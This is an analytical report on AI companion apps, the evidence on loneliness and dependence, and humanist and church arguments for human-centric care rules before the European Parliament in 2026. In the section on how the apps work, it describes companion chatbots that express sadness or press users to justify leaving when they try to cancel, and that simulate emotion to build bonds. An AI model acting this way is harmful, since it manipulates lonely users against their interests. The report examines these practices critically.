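# AI companion apps in health and care: humanist and civil-society objections, the evidence, and the case for human-centric care rules

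## What AI companions are and what human-centric care means

An AI companion is a chatbot that its maker designs or markets for friendship, emotional support or romance. The best-known examples are Replika, which gives each user a single customisable partner, and Character.AI, which offers a large catalogue of characters. *Playing Games with My Heart* (Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) cites counts of 16 active companion apps in 2022 and 337 in July 2025.

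Makers advertise these apps as a source of comfort and better mental wellbeing, which brings them close to health and care. In June 2026 humanist organisations told the European Parliament that the apps could harm public health and erode human-centred care, and that EU law does not fully cover them. Judging that complaint requires both facts about users and a view of what care is.

### How a companion app works

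Such an app runs on a large language model, a program trained on enormous amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. The company inserts written instructions before the conversation to turn the model into a character with a name, an age, a temperament and a way of talking. Users often supply these details. In November 2025, Rauh and colleagues examined five of the most-used companion apps on the Google Play store (Replika, Nomi, Paradot, HiWaifu and Linky). Nomi lets users describe their companion in free text, while Paradot gives each character a job, a home city and a list of likes. Replika adds a "diary" of what the character supposedly did while the user was away.

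A language model keeps nothing from one session to the next, so the software has to give it information from earlier conversations. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) describes one way of doing this. After each conversation, a second model wrote a summary of facts about the user, their preferences and emotions, and the advice the chatbot had given. The software added the summary to the instructions for the next conversation, and weekly summaries condensed the daily ones. Commercial apps similarly draw on stored chat histories, which is how a companion can mention a birthday or an old joke.

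Constant availability does much of the rest. The app answers at three in the morning, and some apps start conversations themselves through notifications.

Companies earn money from these apps through subscriptions, in-app purchases and advertising. All five apps sold an in-app currency, and three gave users some of it as a reward for opening the app each day. HiWaifu played a full-screen video advertisement every time the user opened a chat. Rauh and colleagues looked for "dark patterns", interface designs that benefit the maker at the user's expense. They recorded 87 cases of unclear, missing or misleading information and 100 of skewed choices, such as a large subscribe button beside a tiny X. One researcher read in Paradot that the character was forming memories, tapped to see them and was shown an offer to upgrade. When the researchers wrote that they meant to cancel and delete the app,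 most apps replied with expressions of sadness or pressed them to defend the decision. The researchers sent few messages and stayed away for 25 hours at most, so their findings cover a new user's early experience. Because they tested the apps themselves, the study cannot establish how real users respond.

General-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT run on the same kind of model as companion apps, and they now also have memory, voices and adjustable personalities. The main difference is what the maker sells. BEUC, the European consumer organisation, tested companion products with Sciences Po's law clinic in Paris, and their joint study uses the word "companion" only for systems whose makers promise companionship and emotional support as a primary use. A general assistant may become somebody's confidant without meeting that definition, because its maker did not initially invite the relationship.

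The line is getting harder to draw. Kirk and colleagues studied 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 for relationship-seeking, their term for behaving as if the system wanted a bond, by simulating emotion, claiming lived experience, gradually disclosing things about itself, or showing signs of personal interest. The average score rose by almost one point a year on a ten-point scale, but the size of this trend is somewhat uncertain because another language model did the scoring.

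Therapy apps differ from companion apps because their makers claim to treat something. EU law counts software as a medical device when the manufacturer intends it for purposes such as diagnosing or treating disease, and the manufacturer must then support the claim with clinical evidence. Companion makers tend to avoid medical claims. Replika's store page promised better mental wellbeing and Paradot's promised support and solace, but neither phrase mentions an illness. A distressed user may well miss the difference. The distinction also matters when interpreting research. A good result for a chatbot that clinicians trained to deliver therapy is weak evidence about Replika, and Kirk and colleagues likewise exclude therapeutic systems from their conclusions.

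### How many people use them

Kirk and colleagues surveyed 2,028 UK adults in spring 2025, before a month-long trial of chatbots. They recruited participants through Prolific, an online research panel, and matched the sample to the census on age, gender and race. People often quote the percentages together, but the figures refer to two different groups.

| Share | Of which group | What they reported |
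|---|---|---|
| 33% | All 2,028 adults | Used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year |
| 8% | All 2,028 adults | Did so weekly |
| 4% | All 2,028 adults | Did so daily |
| 68% | Only those who reported any such use | Used general-purpose AI such as ChatGPT |
| 5% | Only those who reported any such use | Used a dedicated AI companion |

The last two rows use a smaller base, according to a chart caption in the *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), where several of the researchers work. Respondents could name more than one product. If that smaller group is the same third of the sample, the 68% is about 22% of all the adults surveyed, and the 5% is fewer than 2%, or about 33 people. A rule that covered only products sold as companions would therefore miss most of the behaviour that worries the critics.

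According to *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (2026), people often start using AI for emotional support by accident, while working on some task with a general assistant. Company reports on ChatGPT and Claude put emotional support at roughly 3% of interactions, a small share of a very large total.

A later survey gives a much higher figure for dedicated companions. Enock and Margetts (2026), in *Large Language Models in the UK*, surveyed 2,002 UK adults in December 2025, and 20.2% said they had at some time used an AI companion such as Replika or Character.AI. The two surveys asked different questions, and growth over a few months can hardly explain so wide a gap. Kirk and colleagues asked which products people had used for company or support, whereas Enock and Margetts counted anyone who had ever tried a companion, including the 31% who had done so only once or twice. Still, 44% of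 those who had tried one used it at least weekly, about 9% of everyone surveyed.

The two surveys' findings on wider emotional use are closer together. Among people who used chatbots at least weekly, 31% used them very often or occasionally for personal and emotional support. Younger people did so more than older people, and women more than men, while men were more likely to use chatbots for role-play.

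Both surveys probably overstate use in the general population. Prolific's members volunteer for online studies. In Enock and Margetts's survey, 93% of respondents had used a language model, compared with 58% in a 2026 Ipsos study for the BBC.

### Loneliness, and how researchers measure it

The World Health Organization (WHO) distinguishes loneliness from social isolation. Its *From loneliness to social connection* (2025) defines loneliness as the painful feeling that arises when a person's relationships fall short of what they want or need, and social isolation as having few relationships or little contact. A person can therefore feel lonely despite a busy social life, or be happy living alone.

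WHO treats loneliness and social isolation as health matters. It estimates that one person in six worldwide is lonely and links loneliness to more than 871,000 deaths a year. It also associates disconnection with heart disease, stroke, diabetes and dementia, and reports that lonely people are twice as likely to become depressed. WHO's *Social connection linked to improved health and reduced risk of early death* (2025) calls on governments to make social connection a public health priority, a month after the World Health Assembly adopted its first resolution on the subject. Researchers can't randomly assign people to years of loneliness, so the mortality estimate rests on studies that follow people over time, and WHO acknowledges that illness itself makes people lonely. The association is strong enough to justify concern, but it doesn't show that anything that lowers a loneliness score will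 lengthen lives.

WHO also divides social connection into structure (how many people one knows and how often one sees them), function (the support one gives and gets) and quality (how the relationships feel). A chatbot might provide some sense of support, but it doesn't increase the number of people one knows. WHO mentions robot companions among the ways to create social contact and says more research is needed to establish which chatbots help and which harm.

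Researchers usually measure loneliness with a questionnaire. Kirk and colleagues used the UCLA-8, a short form of a scale from the University of California, Los Angeles. Respondents mark how often they lack companionship, feel left out or have no one to turn to, and researchers add up the answers. The team measured social contact with the Lubben-6, six questions about how many relatives and friends a person hears from, can confide in and could call on for help. The two scores can diverge. The UCLA-8 also has a weakness in studies of companion apps, because a user who now feels they have someone to turn to may be thinking of the chatbot.

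A survey can show that heavy chatbot users are lonelier than other people, but it cannot show why. The chatbot may have made them lonely, lonely people may have sought it out, or something else, such as illness or bereavement, may have caused both the loneliness and the chatbot use. A randomised controlled trial addresses this by assigning the chatbot to participants at random. With enough participants, the groups start out alike on average, even in ways the researchers did not measure. A difference at the end therefore comes from the treatment or from chance, and researchers can use statistics to estimate how likely a difference that large would be by chance alone.

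Random assignment supports causal conclusions only about differences between the groups it created. Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned people to different versions of a chatbot, but they did not randomly assign them to the month-long study or a separate single-session study, and they label comparisons between the two studies as non-causal. Trials are also limited because they last weeks, enrol people who agree to take part, and produce results that depend on what the comparison group was doing.

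Results often come in standard deviations, because different questionnaires use different points. The standard deviation describes how widely people's scores spread around the average, and the effect is

effect = (average of the treated group − average of the comparison group) ÷ standard deviation.

Suppose loneliness scores have a standard deviation of 5 points and the chatbot group finishes 1 point lower than the comparison group. The effect is 0.2 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person in the chatbot group is then less lonely than about 58% of the comparison group, compared with 50% if the chatbot had no effect. An effect of 0.5 would raise that figure to 69%, and an effect of 0.05 would raise it only to 52%. By convention 0.2 counts as small, though a small effect across millions of users can still matter to a health service. The confidence interval matters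 as much as the estimate. An interval from −0.05 to 0.05 makes a large average effect unlikely, while one from −0.5 to 0.5 is consistent with anything from a moderate benefit to a moderate harm.

### Emotional dependence

Emotional dependence here means relying on a chatbot for comfort in a way that the user finds hard to reduce or that harms other parts of their life. Frequent use alone does not qualify. A related worry is social displacement, where time with a chatbot replaces time with people, which can happen even to users who could easily stop.

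To measure dependence, Kirk and colleagues borrow a distinction from addiction research between "liking", the pleasure of an experience, and "wanting", the drive to go back to it. The two normally rise and fall together, so it is a warning sign when wanting grows while liking fades. They measured liking by ratings of how likeable and engaging the chatbot was, and wanting by sadness at the end of the week's conversations. The participants were ordinary volunteers, and this marker falls well short of a diagnosis.

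Evidence from outside the laboratory is cruder. AISI tracked a Reddit community of Character.AI users during outages, and in one outage in June 2025 posting rose to more than 30 times its usual hourly rate. Many posters described symptoms resembling withdrawal, such as anxiety, restlessness, poor sleep or neglected responsibilities. Because these users chose to post and assessed their own symptoms, we can't tell from this how common such reactions are among all users. The posts do show that some people experience the loss of a companion as more than an inconvenience.

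### Three demands in human-centric care

EU documents on AI often use the term "human-centric" for several demands, and meeting one does not always mean meeting the others. In *Health and wellbeing in the age of artificial intelligence*, a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, Amand-Eeckhout calls for human oversight, insists that AI cannot replace face-to-face contact, and warns of harm to older people if technology begins to replace personal interaction instead of supporting it.

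The first principle of human-centric care is that people make the decisions. A clinician, carer or patient decides on treatment, has the knowledge and authority to overrule the system, and is responsible for the result. Under this principle, software can alert a nurse to visit after a fall, but it must not cancel a visit because of a reassuring score without a person checking.

Presence is a separate question because it concerns who attends to the patient. Someone can sign every decision without ever meeting the patient.

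The third demand, that technology should add to human contact without replacing it, is the hardest to check. An inspector can learn who decides and who visits by looking at the service today, but seeing whether technology has replaced human contact means comparing the service over time. Amand-Eeckhout notes that software which takes over routine monitoring and paperwork can free carers to spend more time with people, but whether it does depends on how managers use the hours saved.

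In a hypothetical home-care service for people recovering from a stroke, a chatbot talks to each patient every morning. A nurse reads the log, decides on every change of medication and calls the doctor when something looks wrong. To pay for the system, the service has stopped the carer's morning visits. Humans still make the decisions, and may even make them better because the nurse now has daily information. But the chatbot has replaced a person, and the patient sees nobody until evening.

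If there had never been a morning visit, the same chatbot would have displaced nothing, and the patient would have gained a daily check. So the third demand needs a baseline that covers what contact the patient had before and what the service would have offered without the chatbot.

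## The humanist statement to the European Parliament, June 2026

Liam Whitton of the charity Humanists UK presented the humanists' complaint at a European Parliament seminar on 9 June 2026. The seminar was part of a dialogue that the EU's treaties require, and that setting limits what a speech there can achieve.

### The Article 17 dialogue

The first two paragraphs of Article 17 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, one of the EU's two main treaties, commit the EU to respecting the status that churches and philosophical organisations have under national law. The third commits it to an "open, transparent and regular dialogue" with both. The philosophical organisations include humanists, freemasons and free-thought societies. *Article 17 TFEU* (Pasikowska-Schnass, 2023) traces the idea to 1994, when Jacques Delors, then President of the European Commission, wanted European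 integration to have an ethical and spiritual side as well as an economic one. The article took effect with the Lisbon Treaty in December 2009.

The European Commission's duty is to hold a dialogue, and nothing in its guidelines obliges it to act on what it hears. Under the guidelines, both sides choose the topic together and either may decline a particular event (European Commission, 2017). An organisation can still insist on a hearing. In 2011 the European Humanist Federation complained that the Commission had refused a dialogue on the exemptions for religious organisations in EU employment equality law. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against EU institutions, found maladministration, and the Commission then wrote its guidelines.

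The Parliament's President puts a vice-president, currently Antonella Sberna, in charge of the Article 17 dialogue. The seminars are public and have no formal place in lawmaking. In February 2026 Sberna met representatives of religious groups to plan future events. According to centralanglican.be's *The Chaplain-President in the European Parliament*, they discussed how to attract MEPs' interest, which suggests that not many MEPs attend. Some Article 17 meetings do involve MEPs who are working on the relevant law. In November 2023, weeks before negotiators agreed on the AI Act, the Parliament held a roundtable called *Artificial intelligence and fundamental human values* (2023) with Brando Benifei and Dragoş Tudorache, the two MEPs leading work on the bill.

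Humanists themselves have doubted that this channel should exist. In *Will the European Parliament resist the institutionalisation of religious lobbying?*, Ercolessi (2019), writing as president of the European Humanist Federation, argued that Article 17 wrongly gives churches and philosophical bodies a status that the rest of civil society lacks. The federation dissolved at the end of 2022 and passed its work to Humanists International, for which Whitton spoke.

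### The seminar of 9 June

Sberna hosted the seminar, "Health and well-being in the age of artificial intelligence", in Brussels. Its theme was how communities can respond to loneliness and online dangers, with separate panels on the regulation of digital environments, health and fundamental rights, and the experience of young people. Parliament President Roberta Metsola and Magnus Brunner, the commissioner responsible for the dialogue, sent video messages, according to COMECE (2026), which represents the EU's Catholic bishops' conferences. Officials from the Commission and from Cyprus, which then held the rotating Council presidency, also took part.

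Humanists UK's *Humanists helping to shape global AI regulations* (2026) lists as speakers the Chief Rabbi of Belgium, Buddhist and Muslim leaders, and people from the Catholic Church, UNICEF and Eurochild. None of the speakers named in the participants' accounts came from a company that makes companion apps.

Whitton is Humanists UK's Director of Advancing Humanism. Humanists International, a federation active in more than 60 countries, has 28 member organisations in 21 EU countries. Whitton told the seminar that humanists care about AI partly because it reopens old questions about what it means to be human, and partly because it may affect people's ability to lead happy lives. The speech dealt with the second concern.

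### The argument about companion apps

Whitton (2026), in *Regulating AI for public health and well-being*, makes the case against companions in a few sentences. Written out in full, it has five steps:

1. Makers sell companion apps as a remedy for a lack of human connection, and the apps do this job far worse than a conversation with a stranger.
2. The apps also have repeated links to worsening mental health and to suicide attempts.
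3. EU law nevertheless puts most chatbots in its "limited risk" tier, which is too light for apps marketed to lonely people.
4. Institutions such as hospitals could adopt companions as well, and the law does not address that case.
5. Good emotional care depends on more than finding the right words, so using companions this way risks lowering the standard of care instead of widening access to it.

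Whitton concludes that the legal framework has a gap, and asks MEPs to recognise it.

The first two steps in Whitton's case for regulation support different remedies. Rules against misleading advertising would be enough if companions were useless but harmless, but if they endanger some users, safety duties make sense even for an app that comforts most people. A trial showing that companions reduce loneliness therefore need not undermine the case for regulation, as long as the evidence of harm is sound.

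The evidence for the first step is weaker than the speech makes it sound. Whitton attributes the words "far inferior" to a 2026 study, but nearly the same phrase appears in Amand-Eeckhout's summary of such a study, in the briefing that MEPs received in May. The experiment seems to be the one Li, Folk and colleagues (2026) report in *Is a Random Human Peer Better Than a Highly Supportive Chatbot*. Its abstract presents "initial evidence" that texting a fellow student "may be more effective". The researchers tested a chatbot they had built themselves, not a commercial app.

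Steps 1 to 3 are about apps that people download for themselves, while steps 4 and 5 are about institutions. Findings from the first setting transfer poorly to the second, where staff may choose the product, supervise its use and read its records. Whitton understates the institutional case by calling it hypothetical. Amand-Eeckhout notes that some places already use robotic pets to comfort people with dementia. Step 5, on falling standards, is a prediction that depends on whether the companion replaces a person who would otherwise have come.

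Whitton's request is modest. An MEP who agreed that a gap exists would still have to choose between a ban, stricter duties under the AI Act, and consumer law, because Whitton expresses no preference in the speech.

### Delayed rules and weaker literacy duties

Whitton's other two points concerned the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of AI Act amendments nearing its final vote. The Omnibus postponed the duties on high-risk systems to December 2027 for standalone systems and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Those duties include designing systems so that people can oversee them. Whitton warned that AI used in diagnosis, triage and care could go unregulated for another 26 months, and that systems already in use by then might escape the rules for good. The 26 months run to the later date, and the wait for standalone systems was about 18 months.

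By the time the rules arrive, hospitals may have reorganised their work around systems that were not built for human oversight, and Whitton expects this to become "a new normal". The European Parliament (2026) justifies the delay on practical grounds, so that the necessary standards and support measures are ready first. Whitton did not respond to that reason, but missing technical standards are a better reason for postponing certification than for postponing a requirement that clinicians be able to overrule the software.

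The original Article 4 of the AI Act required companies to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy. The Omnibus replaced this with a duty to take measures that support it. Whitton feared that the change would leave Europe less prepared for medical misinformation in another pandemic, and asked MEPs to work with industry on a long-term plan for AI, health and digital literacy that would make compliance measurable. Whitton described the change correctly, since the law as passed requires measures but no particular result, as Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) explains. But the duty covers a company's staff and others who operate AI on its behalf. It does little for a member of the public reading false claims about a vaccine, so the link to pandemic misinformation is weak.

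The speech came too late to change much in the Omnibus. Negotiators had reached a provisional agreement on 7 May, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*, and the full Parliament adopted the text on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. The request on companions was better timed, because the Commission did not publish its two proposals, on children's safety online and on manipulative design, until the autumn.

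### The Luxembourg Declaration

Whitton drew the principles in the speech from the Luxembourg Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Human Values, which the general assembly of Humanists International adopted on 6 July 2025. Humanists UK drafted it, and Whitton was one of the principal authors. The AI experts Kate Devlin and Emma Byrne, both patrons of Humanists UK, commented on an early draft, and member organisations then amended it. Humanists UK's *Humanists pass global declaration on artificial intelligence and human values* (2025) describes such declarations as binding statements of organisational policy. They bind the humanist movement but not governments or companies.

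Three of the declaration's ten principles matter most here. The first, on human judgment, is that AI may assist people but must never displace their judgment or responsibility, and that decisions that deeply affect people's lives must stay with humans. The fifth is that protection from harm is a foundation of every AI system, and that states and developers should prevent uses such as discrimination and manipulation. The tenth is that AI's value lies in its contribution to human happiness, which could include more time for "making richer connections with other human beings".

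None of the ten principles mentions companions, loneliness or nursing, so the position on companion apps is Whitton's application of the declaration. The principle on human judgment fits the point about delayed high-risk rules well, because triage and diagnosis involve decisions, but it barely applies to Replika, which makes no decisions about its user. The objection to companions rests mainly on the tenth principle, and the fifth supports it if an app manipulates people into staying.

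A commitment to human happiness cannot rule out companions in advance, a consequence the speech leaves out. If an app helped a shy person practise conversation and then make friends, the tenth principle would count in its favour. The humanist objection therefore depends on evidence about what companions do to people's relationships.

### Eighty years of pastoral care

According to Whitton, humanists in Europe have given patients emotional support for more than 80 years. Humanists UK says the speech drew on the work of pastoral carers in the UK and the Netherlands, who do a hospital chaplain's job for patients who want to talk about illness, fear or death without a religious framework. Whitton told MEPs that these carers have learned to attend to body language, tone, subtext and humour, so that listening "includes, but extends well beyond," finding the right words.

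This testimony comes from people who know the work, and it identifies something specific that a text chatbot misses. If a patient types "I'm fine" while crying, the chatbot receives only the words. Systems that process voice and video may miss less, so the objection is stronger against today's typical app than against AI companions in general. The carers' experience cannot show how patients would fare with a machine, because for most of those 80 years there was no machine to compare. Humanist organisations also provide the service they are defending, which is a reason to want independent evidence but not to dismiss them.

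Near the end of the speech, Whitton quoted the philosopher Bertrand Russell, a former Humanists UK vice president: "The good life is one inspired by love and guided by knowledge." Whitton argued from this that AI can add to knowledge and so help medicine, but "cannot supply love". Russell thought the good life needed both. In the 1925 essay the quotation comes from, he gave the example of holy men who acted with love but without knowledge when they gathered people into churches to pray during a plague, which spread the infection. By that standard, kind intentions do not show that a form of care works, whether a chaplain or a chatbot provides it.

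### Whether simulated empathy is enough

Whitton said that AI "can simulate, but never embody, human empathy, human compassion, or human kinship." This is a claim about what goes on inside the machine. In a speech about health care, listeners will also hear a claim that simulated empathy serves patients badly, which needs a separate argument.

Whitton supports the claim about the machine by appealing to evolution, arguing that people love and care for one another because our ancestors survived by doing so. That explains where human empathy came from, but it doesn't show that nothing else could ever acquire something like it, so the argument doesn't justify "never". If the claim depends on the word "human", it is true by definition and settles nothing about care. It is easier to defend a weaker claim, that a company which writes sadness into a character's instructions has no good evidence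 that anything is sad.

Trials have to establish whether patients do worse, because this cannot be inferred from whether the machine has feelings. Readers take real comfort from novels whose narrators never existed, and a machine with feelings could still give dangerous advice.

In Li and colleagues' experiment, according to UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*, the chatbot expressed more empathy than the students' human partners did, and students were in a better mood after talking to it than after writing in a journal. Yet only the students who texted another person became less lonely. Li suggests that the chatbot users lacked the chance to give something back, since students were more likely to return care when it came from a person. The experiment did not test that explanation. If it is right, a companion's inner states matter to patients indirectly,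 because people may only bother to care for someone they believe has them.

The researchers caution that they found no sign of chatbots making people lonelier, and say that more isolated people, such as older adults, might benefit. Fortune (2026) reports that one loneliness researcher nonetheless cited the study when warning that AI is about to make the loneliness epidemic worse.

The claim about patients is the one that matters for a health rule, because an authority can compare loneliness, depression or hospital admissions in services with and without an AI companion but cannot measure what a language model feels. If good trials showed that patients did equally well with and without one, Whitton's sentence would give no health reason to restrict the product.

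The claim about the machine supports a rule against companion apps saying that they love their users or suffer when users leave, because such statements mislead people whatever their effect on loneliness scores. It also supports the view that a sick person deserves the attention of someone who actually cares, even if a chatbot would produce the same scores. That view is about dignity and is reasonable, but lawmakers who adopt it should defend it as a value and fund the staff it requires.

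### Where the other speakers agreed and differed

Whitton remarked at the seminar on how much the speakers agreed, although they had started from different values. Emmanuel Agius, a Catholic priest and theologian who spoke for COMECE, came closest to Whitton's position on companions. In *Address to the European Parliament*, Agius (2026) complained that the AI Act does not yet adequately deal with systems built to exploit loneliness or dependency, which is nearly the same as Whitton's point about the gap.

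Agius argued on different grounds, relying on *Magnifica Humanitas* (Leo XIV, 2026), the present pope's first encyclical, which like Whitton contrasts simulated empathy with real empathy. For Agius, bonds of love and solidarity make people who they are, and technology that replaces such bonds does "anthropological harm", a harm to the person as a human being. If trials found companions beneficial, Whitton's worry about health would weaken, but Agius's objection could still stand because it concerns what sort of people users become. That also makes it much harder to test.

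Agius added an argument that a secular regulator can use. The encyclical warns less about users mistaking a machine for a person than about users gradually losing the wish for human company. A label saying "you are talking to an AI" addresses only the mistake, so if the pope is right, the AI Act's transparency tier would leave the main danger in place however well companies comply. Agius asked for independent ethical audits with civil society taking part, binding rules on age-appropriate design, and recognition of families and parishes as partners in the work.

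Francesco Di Lillo of The Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints (2026) began from the belief that each person is a child of God. He suggested that the EU interpret the AI Act's risk categories in light of effects on human agency, particularly in emotional settings where AI may start to replace relationships. Under that interpretation, regulators might not need a new law to cover some companion apps, whereas Whitton assumed in making the request that the present law falls short.

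The youth organisations focused more on alternatives for lonely young people than on chatbots. Dragoș Tarța of YMCA Europe (2026) said that nearly one in three young Europeans lacks basic digital skills, which the organisation links to isolation, and asked for dedicated funding for community youth work. Paweł Wątor, speaking for the Catholic youth network Don Bosco International, also wanted investment in community initiatives, education and prevention, according to the Salesian Bulletin's *EU Parliament* (2026). These groups would benefit from such money, but their proposals add something missing from Whitton's, because a youth club might help lonely people make friends and restricting companion apps does not.

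The participants agreed, but in fairly general terms. They could all support "human-centric" AI because the organisers had invited groups that already put human relationships at the centre of their work. The agreement would have meant more if a companion app maker or a contented user had been there to object.

### Dorothea Winter's statement to the Commission

A day earlier, on 8 June, the Commission held its own Article 17 seminar on the ethical and social impact of AI. Humanists International had nominated Dorothea Winter, an applied ethicist at the Humanist University Berlin. *Quo vadis, AI?* (Winter, 2026) is about responsibility for decisions that AI systems help to make, and does not discuss AI companions.

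Winter starts from what philosophers call the problem of many hands. When an AI system discriminates against someone, the designers blame the engineers, and the engineers blame the people who trained the system, who in turn blame the data. Winter compares this with Hannah Arendt's "rule of Nobody", in which people hide behind procedures until the person affected has no one left to argue with. Winter's example is the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which an algorithm treated dual nationality as a risk factor for fraud and the tax authority wrongly accused about 26,000 families.

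Winter's main demand was a right to human review of any consequential automated decision, whether a public authority or a company makes it. A named person or institution would have to answer for the result. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation already contains the principle, and Winter wanted the Parliament to turn it into a positive entitlement. Winter also called for workers to have a say before employers introduce AI that changes their work, and for a public trust, modelled on the physics laboratory CERN, to govern Europe's publicly funded computing power and training data.

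Thomas Ploug, a Danish professor speaking for the Conference of European Churches, similarly argued at the same seminar for "actionable rights" that let people protect themselves (*CEC contributes to EU dialogue on ethical and social impact*, 2026).

Winter's proposal strengthens the part of the humanist case that concerns decisions. If a home-care service cancelled a stroke patient's morning visits based on software output, Winter's rule would let the patient demand that a named person review the decision. The right would not help a lonely person who spends every evening talking to Replika, because there is no decision to review.

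## Texting a chatbot or a fellow student: a two-week experiment on loneliness

Whitton's speech probably drew on an experiment at the University of British Columbia (UBC), in which Li and colleagues tested whether regular conversations with a chatbot make people less lonely. They recruited 296 students in their first semester, who are at risk of loneliness because they have left friends and family behind and often have not yet made new friends. The researchers registered their plan in advance. According to UBC Psychology, they expected the chatbot to work about as well as a human partner, so they showed no sign of wanting it to fail.

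### What the students did

The researchers randomly assigned each student to one of three daily tasks for 14 days, all done on the messaging app Discord. Some texted another first-year student, keeping the same partner throughout. Some texted a chatbot named Sam, and the rest wrote a one-sentence journal entry about their day. The researchers included the journal because a daily routine, or putting the day into words, might make people feel better even without a partner.

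Sam ran on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. The researchers instructed it to listen actively, show empathy and be a positive, supportive friend to a student finding their way at university. They took these qualities, such as acknowledging feelings and sharing in good news, from studies of what makes a good friend. Li told Stephanie Hepburn in *Who Reduces Loneliness Better — an AI Chatbot or a Peer?* that Sam also had a memory, so it could bring up a barbecue the student had mentioned days before. Students in both texting groups sent about eight to ten messages a day.

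Each student filled in the UCLA Loneliness Scale before the study and on day 15, and a short survey every day. The day-15 questionnaire measures loneliness after two weeks of the routine, while the daily surveys can pick up the passing effect of a pleasant chat.

### What changed after two weeks

Loneliness fell by about 9% among students who texted a peer and by about 2% among those who texted Sam, which was no better than the journal. Feelings of isolation and positive mood also improved only in the peer group. But Sam helped with negative mood, and Li compares it to a painkiller that eases the symptom for a while.

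A 9% fall in the total UCLA score is a larger fall in loneliness than it sounds, because under the usual scoring even someone who is never lonely gets a point for every question. UBC's release gives no effect in standard deviations and no confidence interval, but the number of students allows a rough estimate of the precision. With three equal groups of about 99 students, the difference between two groups would have a margin of error of about 0.28 standard deviations either way, or somewhat less after adjusting for starting scores. The margin for the peer group is probably a little wider, because a good match helps both students in a pair. Sam could therefore have reduced loneliness slightly more than the journal did without the researchers being able to detect it.

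The results from the week after the experiment may matter more to universities. The chat rooms stayed open, and 33% of students with a human partner kept using them, compared with 14% of those with Sam and 3% of those with a journal. Freeland Fisher, in *The human advantage we're not leveraging*, adds that 37% of students with a human partner exchanged contact details.

The phrase "far inferior" in Whitton's speech appears in neither the abstract nor UBC's release, so the Parliament's briefing remains the closest match. Even the abstract of the thesis version, Li (2025), *A random human peer is better than a highly supportive chatbot*, is more cautious than its title.

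### An experiment that found chatbots as good as people

*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024) reported that a chatbot relieved loneliness as much as another person did, which looks like the opposite conclusion. Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School led the team, and the *Journal of Consumer Research* published the work in 2026.

In April 2023 the researchers paid people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and assigned them to spend 15 minutes chatting with an AI companion, chatting with another participant, using YouTube or sitting alone with their thoughts. The researchers had built the companion, named Jessie, on a version of GPT-3. Everyone rated how lonely they felt just before and just after. Loneliness fell by 6.8 points with the chatbot and 7.1 points with a person, each about a quarter of a standard deviation.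 It fell by 3.1 points with YouTube, which could have been chance, and rose by 4.9 points among people who sat alone.

The claim that the chatbot matched a person is based on 54 people who talked to Jessie and 46 who talked to a human. The reported averages and test statistics imply a margin of error of about 6.6 points on the difference between those two groups, nearly as large as the relief. The data are therefore consistent with a chatbot that does as well as a person, a good deal worse, or a good deal better. The researchers also excluded 305 of their 601 recruits for failing comprehension checks, most of them on one confusing question, but the results held when they included those people.

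A larger experiment in April 2024 lasted a week. Participants talked for 15 minutes a day to a better chatbot, built on GPT-4 and able to remember earlier conversations, while a control group only answered the loneliness questions once a day. Loneliness fell by an average of 5.9 points (0.20 standard deviations) from before to after the daily chat. More people dropped out of the chatbot group (23%) than the control group (14%), but that cannot explain why loneliness fell within a single session among those who stayed.

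Loneliness also declined gradually over the week in both groups, including the one without the chatbot, so this decline cannot be attributed to the chatbot. The researchers suggest that people may have experienced the daily questions themselves as a kind of care. The abstract of the journal version, *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026), describes "momentary reductions", and De Freitas (2026) states in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* that the benefits did not accumulate from one session to the next.

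### Why the two results differ

| | UBC students | Online adults, 2023 | Online adults, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time with the chatbot | Daily texting for 14 days | 15 minutes, once | 15 minutes a day for 7 days |
| Human partner | A fellow student, the same one for two weeks | A stranger, once | None |
| Other comparisons | One-sentence journal | YouTube, or doing nothing | Loneliness questions only |
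| When researchers measured loneliness | Before the study and on day 15 | Just before and just after | Just before and just after each chat |

The time of measurement probably explains most of the disagreement. If a chat with a bot makes people less lonely for two hours, researchers will find relief when they ask within minutes but none when they ask on day 15. The UBC students' daily surveys fit this explanation, because Sam reduced their negative mood that day but did not change their loneliness. In a passage that Freeland Fisher quotes, the UBC researchers call the relief "not durable enough to shift people's overall sense of loneliness over time."

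The human partners were also different. Jessie was compared with a paid stranger in a fifteen-minute conversation, with little prospect of a second. Sam was compared with someone from the same university, whom the student could meet for lunch and get to know over two weeks. So the finding that a chatbot equals a person may hold for first conversations but not for acquaintances.

A daily journal is a harder comparison for Jessie than doing nothing, because sitting alone for 15 minutes made people lonelier. Part of Jessie's advantage over doing nothing therefore comes from sparing people that experience.

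These differences may not explain everything. Proctor, Birmingham and colleagues (2026) reported at a psychology conference that, in a randomised study of 297 people, human conversation reduced loneliness more than a chatbot did. One more study of that size cannot settle whether the two work equally well, but it is a reason not to treat that as established.

### Being heard, giving care and being known

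In psychologists' standard account, closeness develops when one person discloses something and the other's response makes the first feel understood, validated and cared for. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* points out that a responsive chatbot should produce a sense of connection if this account is complete.

Evidence from De Freitas and colleagues, who compared several versions of a chatbot, supports the account. Knowledge at Wharton's *Can an AI Chatbot Be Your Friend?* reports that a useless version had no effect on loneliness, a helpful but neutral one had a small effect, and a friendly, empathetic one had the largest. Feeling heard explained more of the reduction in loneliness than the chatbot's conversational skill did.

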